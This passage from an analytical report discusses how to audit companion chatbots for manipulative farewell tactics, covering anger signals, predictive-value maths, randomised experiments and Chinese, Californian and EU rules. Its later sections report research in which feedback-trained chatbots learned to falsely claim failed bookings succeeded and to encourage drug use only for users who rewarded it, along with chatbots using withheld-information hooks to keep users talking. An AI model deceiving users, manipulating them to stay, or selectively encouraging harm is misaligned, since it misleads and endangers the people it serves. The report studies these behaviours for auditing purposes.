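The researchers then asked a stronger model to compare the faulty and fixed versions in cases where the larger model had fixed the problem only with feedback. The stronger model preferred the fixed version in only 55% of the cases with spoiled answers and 34% of those with real complaints. In the rest, it chose the faulty version or called a tie.

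An auditor could easily make the same mistake by using a language model to check whether each complaint is justified, because the model may miss something the user noticed in the chatbot's message.

Vague feedback also helped in a smaller test on spoiled answers. Telling the models only that something was wrong raised the share of problems fixed from 86.3% to 89.7% for the larger model and from 49.2% to 59.5% for the smaller one. Angry users often say no more than that, so even an inarticulate reply may be worth investigating.

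The title overstates the case, since the larger model fixed most problems without any feedback. The results for real complaints are also less certain, because a model judged whether each problem had been fixed and a human check agreed with it only weakly (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the spoiled answers). These complaints were about the quality of answers. Nobody has shown that users have a similar advantage in detecting manipulation, and the withheld-information hook suggests that they often don't.

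Before the test, the researchers used a model to remove complaints that reflected one person's preferences, such as wanting a vegan recipe without having asked for one. This left only 47.9% of the complaints. Anger is likely to reflect personal preferences too, since one user may enjoy a clingy chatbot that another can't stand.

### Dissatisfaction that never reaches the chat

Users often keep their reactions to themselves. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) gave 26 college students a browser extension for reporting on their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks. The researchers analysed 194 reports, each of which included the conversation, a satisfaction rating, and notes on what the student had wanted and how it had gone.

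The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet about 23% of the conversations had failed by the students' own account. In 11 of the 45 failures, the student was clearly dissatisfied, but the conversation and notes didn't contain enough evidence to identify a cause. One of these students wrote that the result "still sounded very AI".

Another student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. The student wrote in a note that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time, but nothing in the transcript suggested a failure, so a classifier given only the transcript would have found no complaint.

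Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. A long conversation may therefore be a sign of trouble, as it was when people argued with a chatbot that wouldn't accept a goodbye. Other students gave up, including one who wrote, "I felt like it was too much work to continue troubleshooting so I stopped." In the company's records, that student would look the same as one who left satisfied.

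The students chose which conversations to report, so these failure rates don't apply to all their ChatGPT use. Jin and colleagues also found that users left reactions unsaid, in a larger group of 1,058 people who wrote down their private reactions while they chatted. One person preparing for a conference trip thought that the chatbot's checklist was generic and didn't address the conference, but their next message only asked for a more structured breakdown. Leading models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation.

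### Frustration in the voice

Speech could reveal irritation that a transcript leaves out. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, tested eight models that take in sound directly. They used synthetic speech to record 353 tasks, such as mathematics problems, in four versions each, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. They asked the models to ignore the words and say whether the voice was neutral or frustrated.

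When the wording was neutral, no model recognised the frustrated voice in more than 3.1% of recordings. Ten human listeners, who heard 15-second excerpts, called 56% of the frustrated voices frustrated, but also 25% of the neutral ones. They were right 65.3% of the time overall. Seven of the eight models could detect strongly acted anger, so they struggled with milder frustration. The models also relied on the words despite their instructions. When only the wording was frustrated, they labelled 40% to 75% of recordings frustrated.

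The researchers could inspect the internal activity of two models, and trained a simple classifier on it. Given two recordings of the same task, the classifier identified the frustrated voice 67% of the time in one model and 69% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy had fallen to 61% and 54% by the point where the models produced their answers. Some information about the frustration had entered the models, but little of it reached their answers.

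An auditor therefore can't rely on asking a voice model whether a user sounded annoyed. Reading the model's internal activity might help, but 67% accuracy is not very high, and real users don't supply a calm recording of the same sentence for comparison. Frustrated users may also sound different from these synthetic voices.

### Who leaves a trace

Each kind of record leaves out different people.

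| Trace | Who supplies it | Who stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | People willing to press a button | Most users, most of the time |
| Written complaints | People who can say what bothered them and think it worth reporting | People who noticed nothing, feel embarrassed or have given up |
| Rephrased requests | People who still want an answer | People who settle for a poor answer or leave |
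| Voice | People who speak to the chatbot | People who type, and angry people who sound calm |
| Abandoned sessions | People who leave, for any reason | Angry people who stay to argue |
| Short surveys | People willing to answer questions afterwards | People who have already left or are tired of the app |

Thumbs ratings are easy to collect but scarce. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found them on fewer than 2% of the reports from the tools it studied. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 31% of a chatbot's users gave at least one rating, but only 2.2% of its messages got a thumbs down. Users usually objected that a message was nonsensical or off topic, and marked only 0.1% of messages as inappropriate.

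The design of the feedback form also affects what people report. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and examined the app's feedback features as of May 2023. The open-text form had tick boxes based on whether an answer was helpful, honest and harmless. They concluded that the design encouraged quick, individual comments on performance and discouraged discussion among users. A user who found a chatbot too clingy would have had no obvious box to tick. Discussion can also bring out complaints that a form would miss, as it did when participants in the farewell experiment compared experiences on Reddit.

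Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about pressure, but many people skip them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling*, collected 2,382 counselling sessions but received client ratings for only 479. If clients who disliked a session were less likely to rate it, the average rating would be too favourable.

Combining sources such as ratings, complaints and survey answers helps only if they miss different people. Someone who quietly gives up may leave none of these, and combining them will not reveal that person.

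### Adding up the replies

Even a weak reaction can show up in the totals if there are enough replies. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of ragebait on Japanese X, found anger in 26.6% of replies to ragebait and 4.3% of replies to other posts. The difference is large, even though most replies to ragebait contained no anger. Part of the difference is circular, because the study defines ragebait partly by its potential to make people angry. An auditor can avoid this circularity by choosing the suspect chatbot messages before looking at any replies.

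The auditor also has to correct for the classifier's mistakes. On a separate set of counselling sessions, RECAP flagged 17% of client messages as resistant. In its earlier tests, it had caught about 90% of resistant messages and wrongly flagged about 7% of the others. If it made mistakes at the same rates here, the true share, s, satisfies:

0.17 = 0.90 × s + 0.07 × (1 − s)

This gives a true share of about 12%, so more than a third of the messages it flagged would not be resistant at all.

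Comparing replies to suspect messages with replies to plain goodbyes removes some of this error, but only if the classifier makes mistakes equally often in both groups. The rates may differ, because a dramatic plea probably draws more joking protests than "Goodbye and take care" does. The auditor should therefore have people read a random sample of replies from each group, including replies the classifier labelled calm, to estimate the classifier's error rates for each group.

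## Designing an audit and calculating what an alarm means

Suppose an auditor has software that never mistakes a joke for anger, and it finds a user's angry reply to a message that a chatbot sent when the user tried to leave. The probability that the chatbot manipulated the user depends mostly on numbers the auditor can't get from the reply.

### What one angry reply is worth

The formula is the same as for the smoke alarms:

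positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The farewell research supplies two of these numbers, at least roughly. Of the people in the coded sample who wrote back after a manipulative farewell, 14.8% reacted negatively, so we can use 14.8% as the hit rate. In the five apps that used such farewells, 37.4% of the answers to goodbyes were manipulative, and that can be the base rate. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure a false-alarm rate, so let's assume that 2% of people who answer a harmless farewell do so angrily. Then:

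(0.148 × 0.374) ÷ (0.148 × 0.374 + 0.02 × 0.626) ≈ 82%

About four in five angry replies would point to real manipulation. If the app manipulated only 1% of departing users, the result would be very different:

(0.148 × 0.01) ÷ (0.148 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 7%

The base rate also depends on which conversations the auditor searches. De Freitas and colleagues searched real conversations for 60 common farewell expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, but in only about 12% of those from Flourish and from an earlier experiment. (The "nearly a quarter" mentioned earlier applies only to Cleverbot.) If 12% of conversations contain a goodbye and 37.4% of goodbyes get a manipulative answer, about 4.5% of all conversations contain a manipulative answer to a goodbye. An auditor who searches every conversation for anger,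 and not only those with goodbyes, therefore has a base rate of about 4.5% instead of 37.4%.

The table shows the results for 10,000 cases, still assuming a 2% false-alarm rate. The last row assumes that all the manipulative messages are withheld-information hooks, which drew negative reactions from only 4.1% of the people who replied.

| Hit rate | Base rate | Angry and manipulated | Angry but not manipulated | Positive predictive value |
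|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.8% | 37.4% | 554 | 125 | 82% |
| 14.8% | 4.5% | 67 | 191 | 26% |
| 14.8% | 1% | 15 | 198 | 7% |
| 4.1% | 1% | 4 | 198 | 2% |

An alarm that is right 2% of the time is nearly useless for judging a single conversation, though it doubles the auditor's estimate of the chance of a hook from 1%. If the false-alarm rate were 5% instead of 2%, anger would be rarer after a hook than after a harmless farewell, so an angry reply would make a hook slightly *less* likely. For the five tactics together, a false-alarm rate of 5% would lower the 82% to 64% and the 7% to 3%.

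Even in the most favourable row, an auditor learns very little from a calm reply. When 37.4% of farewells are manipulative, the share among users who reply calmly is still about 34%. Anger can justify a closer look at a conversation, but an auditor can't rule out manipulation because the user stayed calm.

The hit rates describe only people who wrote back, so strictly the base rate should also be the share of manipulative farewells among those users. Hardly anyone answers a plain goodbye, so that share will be higher than 37.4%, and the first figure may be too low. The false-alarm rate is a guess, and whoever runs an audit should measure it before quoting any of these percentages.

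### Why a randomised comparison does better

The calculation above uses the base rate to infer the cause of a user's anger. The auditor doesn't need the base rate if the company runs an experiment, randomly giving some departing users the suspect farewell and others a harmless one. She then knows who got which, and only has to check whether one group gets angrier.

The number of replies she needs in each group is approximately:

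n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of anger in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For the hook at 4.1% and a harmless farewell at 2%, n comes to about 1,050. A popular app could collect that many replies in a day. So a signal that was right 2% of the time about individual users can still reliably show that a message angers people on average.

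| What the auditor compares | Rates | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, all five tactics against a harmless farewell | 14.8% and 2% | 70 |
| Anger, the hook against a harmless farewell | 4.1% and 2% | 1,050 |
| Monthly cancellations, invented large effect | 10% and 8% | 3,210 |
| Monthly cancellations, invented small effect | 8.5% and 8% | 47,500 |
| No true difference | equal | no number is enough |

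The last row may describe churn after the hook, since people who read it were no keener to quit than people who read the plain reply. If the true difference is zero, a bigger experiment will only confirm that more precisely. With 50,000 users in each group and cancellations at 8%, the margin of error would be about a third of a percentage point either way. The company could then truthfully say that its hooks don't drive customers away, but the experiment wouldn't show whether the hooks manipulate users.

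For each farewell, the auditor should divide the number of angry users by the number of people who received it, including those who left without replying. Comparing only the people who reply causes two problems. After Jessie's plain goodbye, participants sent an average of 0.23 messages, so at most 23% of them can have written back, and the auditor would need at least 4,600 plain goodbyes to collect 1,050 replies. The few who answer a plain goodbye may also be unusually chatty or unusually annoyed, which would bias the comparison even though the company assigned the farewells at random.

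### An audit in order

A full audit of farewells could run as follows:

1. Trained coders judge the chatbot's answers to goodbyes against a written definition of manipulation, without seeing how users responded.
2. The company randomly assigns half of its users to a comparison group. Whenever the chatbot is about to send one of them a suspect farewell, the system sends a neutral one instead.
3. The auditor measures anger, repeated attempts to leave, regret some time later and actual churn.
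4. She analyses the results separately for each tactic and for groups of users she has named in advance.
5. She contacts people who left, from both groups, and asks them why.

The coding has to come first because it is the only step that addresses manipulation directly. The experiment can show that a farewell makes people stay or makes them angry, but a message that isn't manipulative might do either. In the farewell research, two authors devised the categories and also applied them. An auditor would do better to use coders with no stake in the result, hide the app's name from them, and mix in harmless farewells to see how many they wrongly label manipulative.

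Coders may also need to see what the chatbot did next. "I want to say one more thing" is a courtesy if the chatbot then reminds the user about a medical appointment, but a tactic to keep the user in the conversation if it has nothing in particular to say.

In the second step, the company only withholds some of the manipulative messages it would otherwise have sent. This makes the experiment much easier to defend than one that adds manipulation. The company should assign each user, rather than each message, to a group, because if someone got a plea on Monday and a friendly goodbye on Tuesday and then cancelled their account, the company couldn't tell which message had led to the cancellation.

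The neutral reply could follow Chen and Hiniker's recommendation that companions accept the end of a relationship with grace and match their intimacy to the user's instead of always trying to increase it. It would accept that the user is leaving but be warm and in character, unlike the cold "Okay. That's all for now" in the reading experiment. A third group could get an honest question, a condition the live experiment lacked. If users answer the hook much more often than the honest question, the auditor has better evidence that the hook does more than invite an answer.

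Anger shows up within minutes, but churn may take months, so the auditor has to keep everyone in their original group until the audit ends. The auditor still counts a user who deletes the app after a week and includes the date they left in the result. Excluding these users would remove the people whose reactions the audit is meant to find.

Analysing every tactic separately makes false positives more likely. Six tactics and four measures give 24 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance alone. With three groups of users, there would be 72 comparisons, and between three and four would look significant by chance. The auditor should say beforehand which few comparisons matter most and treat the rest as leads to investigate.

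The other difficulty is getting a large enough sample. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in roughly one in 300 Claude interactions. At that rate, an auditor who wanted 1,050 replies from vulnerable people in each group would need about 315,000 interactions per group, all ending in a goodbye and a reply. Hardly anyone but a large company could collect that many. For small groups, reading the conversations and interviewing people may be more sensible than waiting for statistical significance.

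Few of those who left are likely to answer follow-up questions, since people rarely spend time on an app they have deleted. It helps to ask permission when users join, pay them for answering and contact both groups in the same way. The auditor can at least compare the groups' reasons for leaving if 30% of leavers from each answer, but the comparison may mean nothing if 40% answer from one group and 15% from the other.

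Suppose the audit finds that coders consider the hook manipulative and that it keeps people for an extra 80 seconds, but that it produces no anger, regret or churn. The lack of these reactions shows only that users didn't mind the hook or didn't notice it, so it isn't evidence that the hook is not manipulative.

### Second goodbyes, regret and the price of a limit

Repeated goodbyes look more promising than anger. In the coded sample, 75.4% of the people who wrote back restated that they were leaving, about five times as many as reacted negatively. This signal could therefore produce about five times as many false alarms as anger and still have the same positive predictive value. If 10% of people who answer a harmless farewell also restate that they are leaving, that value would be 82% and 7% at the two base rates, about the same as for anger, but the signal would catch about five times as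 many manipulative farewells.

That 10% is another assumption, and it could easily be too low, because some users say goodbye twice out of politeness, such as by answering "Goodbye and take care" with "bye!" To exclude them, the auditor should count only users who repeat that they are going after the chatbot has failed to accept it. The signal probably also works less well for the hook, because everyone in the sample who answered it was curious, and a user who writes "Sure what is it?" has stopped trying to leave for the moment.

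The total number of goodbyes is a poor audit measure, because people may say goodbye more often to a chatbot they are fond of. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) treated goodbyes as a sign of attachment in experiments that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. Moderately relationship-seeking versions drew the most goodbyes, but the most relationship-avoiding ones also drew many, and the overall difference between seeking and avoiding was not significant. The link between relationship-seeking and goodbyes appeared only when people used the chatbot repeatedly. A rise in goodbyes could therefore reflect affection or politeness. An auditor can avoid most of this ambiguity by counting how many users who have said goodbye once have to say it again.

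Surveys can detect regret in people who felt fine at the time. A week after a conversation, the company might ask, "You said goodbye and then chatted for six more minutes. Would you rather have left when you first said goodbye?" Chat records are poor evidence of such regret. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, for privacy reasons, so they would have missed a user who sent someone a message Claude had drafted and complained about it in a new conversation the next day.

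People regret things that nobody manipulated them into, such as watching another episode of a television series, so the survey needs the same randomised comparison group. The survey also misses users who never learn they were manipulated. The auditor could tell half of the people surveyed that the chatbot had nothing particular to say when it promised "one more thing", and check whether more of them than of the other half wish they had left. However, some would say so only because the question implies that they should.

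People might take more care with a decision about their own money than with a survey answer. Suppose the company offers a setting that makes the chatbot accept every goodbye immediately. Each user names the most they would pay for it, and a computer then draws a price at random. A user who named $2 gets the setting for $1.20 if the computer draws $1.20, and gets nothing if it draws $3. The amount named affects whether the sale happens but not the price, so users gain nothing by exaggerating or bargaining.

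If users shown hooks for a month would pay more for this setting than users shown neutral farewells, the hooks have probably kept them longer than they wanted. If users would pay little, the result is harder to interpret, because some can't spare the money, others refuse on principle to pay an app to stop pestering them, and those who mistake the hooks for friendliness have no reason to pay. The company could instead offer the setting for free and count how many people switch it on, which is a cruder measure but doesn't depend on their ability or willingness to pay.

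### Testing the chatbot without its users

An auditor can also test a chatbot's output without waiting for users to react. Several benchmarks do this by sending prepared messages to a model and having judges, usually other language models, label the replies.

*DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 chatbot models for dark patterns by sending each one 660 prompts. On average, dark patterns appeared in 48% of the 9,240 replies, ranging from 30% for the best model to 61% for the worst. Sycophancy was the rarest category, at 13%. User retention, the category closest to this report's subject, reached 97% for Llama 3 70b. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, with GPT-4o among the newest, so these figures are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

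The benchmark's rates aren't base rates either, because its prompts give models an opportunity to misbehave and most real messages don't. An auditor who used 97% as the base rate when calculating positive predictive value would conclude that almost every angry user had been manipulated.

For *INTIMA*, which focuses on companionship, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) drew on psychological theory and user data to write 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours. They sorted replies into those that reinforce companionship, those that maintain boundaries and those that do neither. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all the models they tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4). However, reinforcing companionship is not the same as manipulating someone, and Kaffee and colleagues consider both emotional support and appropriate boundaries important for users' wellbeing.

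The original INTIMA evaluation used one judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) kept its measures, including one for retention and engagement, but had three judges rate replies to people who disclose personal matters. All three gave different ratings in only 1.57% of cases. If they had chosen at random among "low", "medium" and "high", this would have happened 22% of the time. The low figure is somewhat reassuring, but it could also occur because most replies were obviously "low" or because the judges shared a blind spot.

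Newer tests run for several turns, which matters because pressure often builds up. *CompanionSafe* (2026) gives the simulated user a detailed background and tests, among other things, whether a companion respects a wish to leave. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite passes because, according to the judge's explanation, it provided a receipt the user had asked for and avoided coercive language, commands and attempts to block the exit. A hook, the most effective tactic in the farewell experiments, uses none of those three either, so it might well pass too unless the judge's instructions mention withheld information.

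Experience with websites suggests this danger is real. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) tested a language model that navigated sites in search of dark patterns. The model did well when the trick was visible on the page and worst with hidden information, where it scored 54.8% on a measure that combines the share of cases it found with the share of its findings that were right. As with the hook, the problem is something missing, which the agent can discover only by continuing through several steps.

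A large advantage of benchmarks is that users' feelings can't distort the result, so a model can't score higher because people are grateful for its flattery. But a benchmark usually tests a bare model, while a companion app adds a character, memories of earlier chats and its own instructions. It makes sense to use benchmarks to find suspect behaviour cheaply and then run the experiment on the actual product.

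### Who could run it

Only the developer can carry out the whole audit, because it controls what the chatbot sends, knows who cancelled and can contact people who left. Companies already have the means to run such experiments. The A/B tests OpenAI ran before its April 2025 update were of the same kind, with different measures. But a company that earns money from longer conversations has an interest in choosing a lenient definition of manipulation or not publishing the result.

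Outside researchers can do parts of this audit. Anyone can open an account, say goodbye a few hundred times and classify the replies. De Freitas and colleagues could automate this for Chai and Flourish because both offered software access. Researchers can also ask users to donate their chat histories, which would let them count second goodbyes in long relationships that no test account can imitate. But outside researchers can't randomise what a commercial app sends. People who donate their chats are also unlikely to resemble people who deleted the app in disgust, and they may leave out embarrassing conversations.

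Privacy makes it hard for others to check such work. De Freitas and colleagues published their materials, data and analysis code, but ethical restrictions prevented them from sharing the transcripts, so another team can't recode the replies under a stricter definition of anger.

Depending on where the users live, regulators may be able to require a company to run the experiment and hand over the results, and the company may have to stop if the results are bad.

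### China's rule on leaving

China's interim measures on human-like AI services contain the rule that applies most directly to farewells. A provider must promptly stop the service when a user asks to leave, and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The measures apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Five government departments issued them jointly, and they took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026).

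This rule protects adults as well as children, whether the user was angry, charmed or indifferent. On its face, it covers teasers meant to keep the user chatting as well as pleas to stay. Records of a user saying goodbye a second time would be close to direct evidence of a violation. The measures mention on-screen controls, voice commands and keywords as ways to leave, so officials may still have to decide whether "I should get some sleep" counts as a request to leave.

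A separate article forbids using emotional manipulation to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. A violation would be harder to prove for a farewell, because someone would have to show both an unreasonable decision and a harm, and staying another minute and a half may be neither.

Providers must send the authorities a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service and how the company handles complaints. Outside researchers have no general right to see the chats, and providers may not share them with third parties without the user's explicit consent unless the law provides otherwise. But users must be able to copy their own chat histories, which should make it easier to donate them to researchers.

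The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for serious cases or a refusal to comply at about $15,000, or twice that if the violation endangers life and health. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which a large company would fear much more.

### California's rules for children

California's new law, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide, protects only children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, with support from OpenAI. Most of its obligations start on 1 July 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, because it defines chatbots by what they can do, not by how companies market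 them.

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "discouraging the child from taking breaks" or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently. It also covers disproportionate flattery, claims to have emotions, and requests for money framed as necessary to keep the relationship going. A chatbot that said "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" would violate at least one of these provisions. A hook also discourages breaks, but less obviously, and an operator might dispute that it does.

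The law also defines a dark pattern as a design choice with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Because this definition depends on effect, an experiment could help determine whether a design choice meets it. But the law bans dark patterns only in the design of the safety features and controls it requires, such as parental settings, not in everything the chatbot writes.

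Operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must cite the public benchmarks they consulted. This gives tests like INTIMA a role in the law, but an operator that relied on public benchmarks alone must justify running no other evaluations, even if its chatbot scored well.

The first independent audits are due by 1 January 2029 for chatbots already available, and then every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably covers many specialised companion apps. Auditors get access to all documentation reasonably necessary for their work, but a company may forbid them to copy it or insist that they read it on its premises. The law does not expressly entitle them to run experiments on users.

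In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) described an earlier version of the bill, which would have given qualified researchers anonymised and aggregated audit data and included a risk assessment with data from actual use. Neither is in the law that Newsom signed. The full audit reports are confidential once the attorney general has them, but companies must publish a high-level summary.

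### What Europe adds

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. This harm requirement would make it hard to apply the ban to a single farewell, but an auditor would have a stronger case if a chatbot's farewells had kept a lonely user up every night for a year.

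A different law, the Digital Services Act, provides access to data. The European Commission placed ChatGPT under the Act's strictest rules on 31 August 2026, a first for an AI chatbot according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The deadline for compliance is in January 2027, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (Slaughter and May, 2026). Services under these rules must undergo independent audits every year, and vetted researchers can apply for data to study systemic risks, including serious harm to people's mental wellbeing.

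This could become the best route for outsiders who want to study second goodbyes at scale, but it has gaps. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, which most companion apps probably don't reach. The Commission also classified ChatGPT as a search engine, so researchers may have to argue for access to conversations that involved no search. The act's ban on manipulative interfaces applies to online platforms and seems not to cover search engines.

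### Whether the law needs an angry user

None of these manipulation rules requires the user to have been angry, so a company could break any of them while its users were happy. China's rule on leaving depends on what the provider does after a user asks to exit, California's list depends on what the chatbot tells a child, and the European ban depends on distorted decisions and harm.

Users' feelings can still matter in a lawsuit or an investigation. In California, a child who sues over emotional harm must have suffered serious emotional distress, which is much more than irritation and need not include anger. Public prosecutors don't have to show such distress. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, even if no one complained. The attorney general must also set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots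 by 2028. Most reports will presumably come from angry users or their parents, so investigators will hear least about the tactics that people enjoy.

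## What happens when a developer optimises against user anger

A developer that finds many angry replies in its records could train the chatbot to avoid provoking anger, or release only versions that provoke little. Anger reveals some manipulative messages, mostly the ones that users notice and dislike. Either step would remove those messages but leave the manipulation that users enjoy or overlook, which anger rarely reveals.

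If several waiters at a restaurant pad the bills and the owner sacks every waiter who gets a complaint, the clumsy ones leave while the charming ones keep overcharging customers. An empty complaints book is then no longer evidence of honest bills. A measure tends to become unreliable when people make it a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

### A score for each farewell

Suppose a developer wants long conversations but doesn't want to lose customers. It gives each possible reply to a goodbye a score:

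score = effect on messages − w × effect on churn intent

The weight w is how much the developer cares about churn relative to messages. Each effect is the difference, in standard deviations, that De Freitas and colleagues found between a tactic and a neutral goodbye, so the neutral goodbye scores 0.

| Reply | Score | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | Scores below the neutral goodbye when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
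| Withheld-information hook | 1.31 + 0.09w | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.49 | never |
| Pressure to respond | 0.67 − 0.49w | 0.67 | 0.18 | –0.31 | w is above 1.4 |
| Restraint | 0.61 − 0.96w | 0.61 | –0.35 | –1.31 | w is above 0.6 |
| Premature exit | 0.53 − 0.08w | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 | w is above 6.6 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.43 − 0.80w | 0.43 | –0.37 | –1.17 | w is above 0.5 |
| Neutral goodbye | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

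A developer picks the hook whether it cares only about messages or also cares a great deal about churn, because the hook scores better than the neutral goodbye and every other tactic at any weight on churn of zero or more. As that weight increases, the penalty rules out restraint and neglect quite quickly, and eventually everything except the hook.

The hook's small advantage on churn intent (–0.09) could easily be due to chance, but the hook would still win if the effect were zero, because it would score 1.31 at every weight. Even if the true effect were about +0.11, the unfavourable end of its margin of error, the neutral goodbye would win only at weights above about 12. A weight of 12 means the developer cares as much about one standard deviation of churn intent as about 12 standard deviations of messages.

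These scores are only illustrative, because the inputs come from two studies with different neutral replies, and the churn figures are stated intentions. But the conclusion depends only on the finding that the hook kept people talking without measurably making them want to quit. Any tactic that did the same would survive this kind of penalty.

The same data show how such a selection might look in a company's records. With the mix of tactics found in the audit, excluding ignored goodbyes, which the experiment did not test, about 13% of the people who write back would react negatively, and users would send an average of 1.5 messages after saying goodbye. If the company replaced all of these farewells with hooks, negative reactions would fall to about 4% and messages would rise to 3.6. The company could report that it had cut hostile replies by more than two thirds, although it was sending just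 as many manipulative farewells as before.

If it had switched to plain goodbyes instead, messages would have dropped to about 0.2. An auditor who sees anger fall should therefore check whether people are also leaving faster.

### Ordinary product decisions

This selection doesn't require any machine learning. A product manager could read the farewell research, delete the tactics that people hated and keep the others. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that apps should seriously consider whether to keep using such tactics, or at least "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others". The second option is reasonable business advice for a company worried about lawsuits and cancellations, and the obvious tactic to keep is the hook. De Freitas and colleagues point out that tactics which work without attracting notice are "especially tempting for firms", and that this should worry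 regulators.

A well-meant rule could have the same result, without anyone at the company intending to manipulate users. Suppose the company withdraws any farewell that gets hostile replies more than 5% of the time. Going by the coded conversations, restraint, neglect, pressure and premature exit would all fail this test, and the hook, at 4.1%, would pass.

### Chai and Meta

Chai, one of the apps in the farewell audit, had already tried something close to this scoring rule. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), its researchers describe training reward models on the app's records to predict how users would respond to a message. One model predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it, and a third whether both would happen. At each turn, the app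 showed the highest-scoring of four possible replies.

The researchers compared these models with an unfiltered chatbot over 30 days, using separate groups of new users:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

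Avoiding rejected replies raised retention more than prolonging conversations did, and combining the two raised it most. Much of this improvement may be harmless, since people also regenerate replies that are dull or make no sense. But the combined target, like the farewell score, favours messages that keep people talking without putting them off. A hook would probably score well, because curious users reply to it and have little reason to regenerate it.

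Irvine and colleagues did not measure manipulation, so we don't know whether their system selected for it. In the later audit, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them. The experiment does show that a company can optimise against subtle signs of dissatisfaction and benefit from doing so. An auditor who planned to treat use of the regenerate button as a sign of discomfort would have found that Chai was already optimising to reduce it.

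Training on approval can also make a chatbot too quick to say goodbye, the opposite of clinging. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model for the Meta AI chatbot partly on the heart reactions that users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. The most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. The model had learned to write closing messages because users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat.

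The chatbot's repeated goodbyes were easy to notice because they were absurd, but the researchers might not have noticed a hook to keep users talking as easily. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely reacted to them with a heart. A target based on anger would probably have the same bias, because people dislike being refused, and the developer would need a separate safety target to correct it.

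### Simulated users who can be exploited

Neither company reported whether its training produced manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used language models to simulate users and repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the conversations these users rated best and worst.

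In one task, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, and they couldn't see what the tool had done. Optimising against their annoyance taught the chatbot to say that the booking had succeeded instead of admitting the error.

In another task, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them. Among 10,000 users, 200 would receive dangerous encouragement. The anger rate would still look normal, because those 200 would approve of the encouragement and the other 9,800 would get proper advice.

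The researchers tried two kinds of fix:

- They mixed ordinary safety data into the training. In the therapy task, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks.
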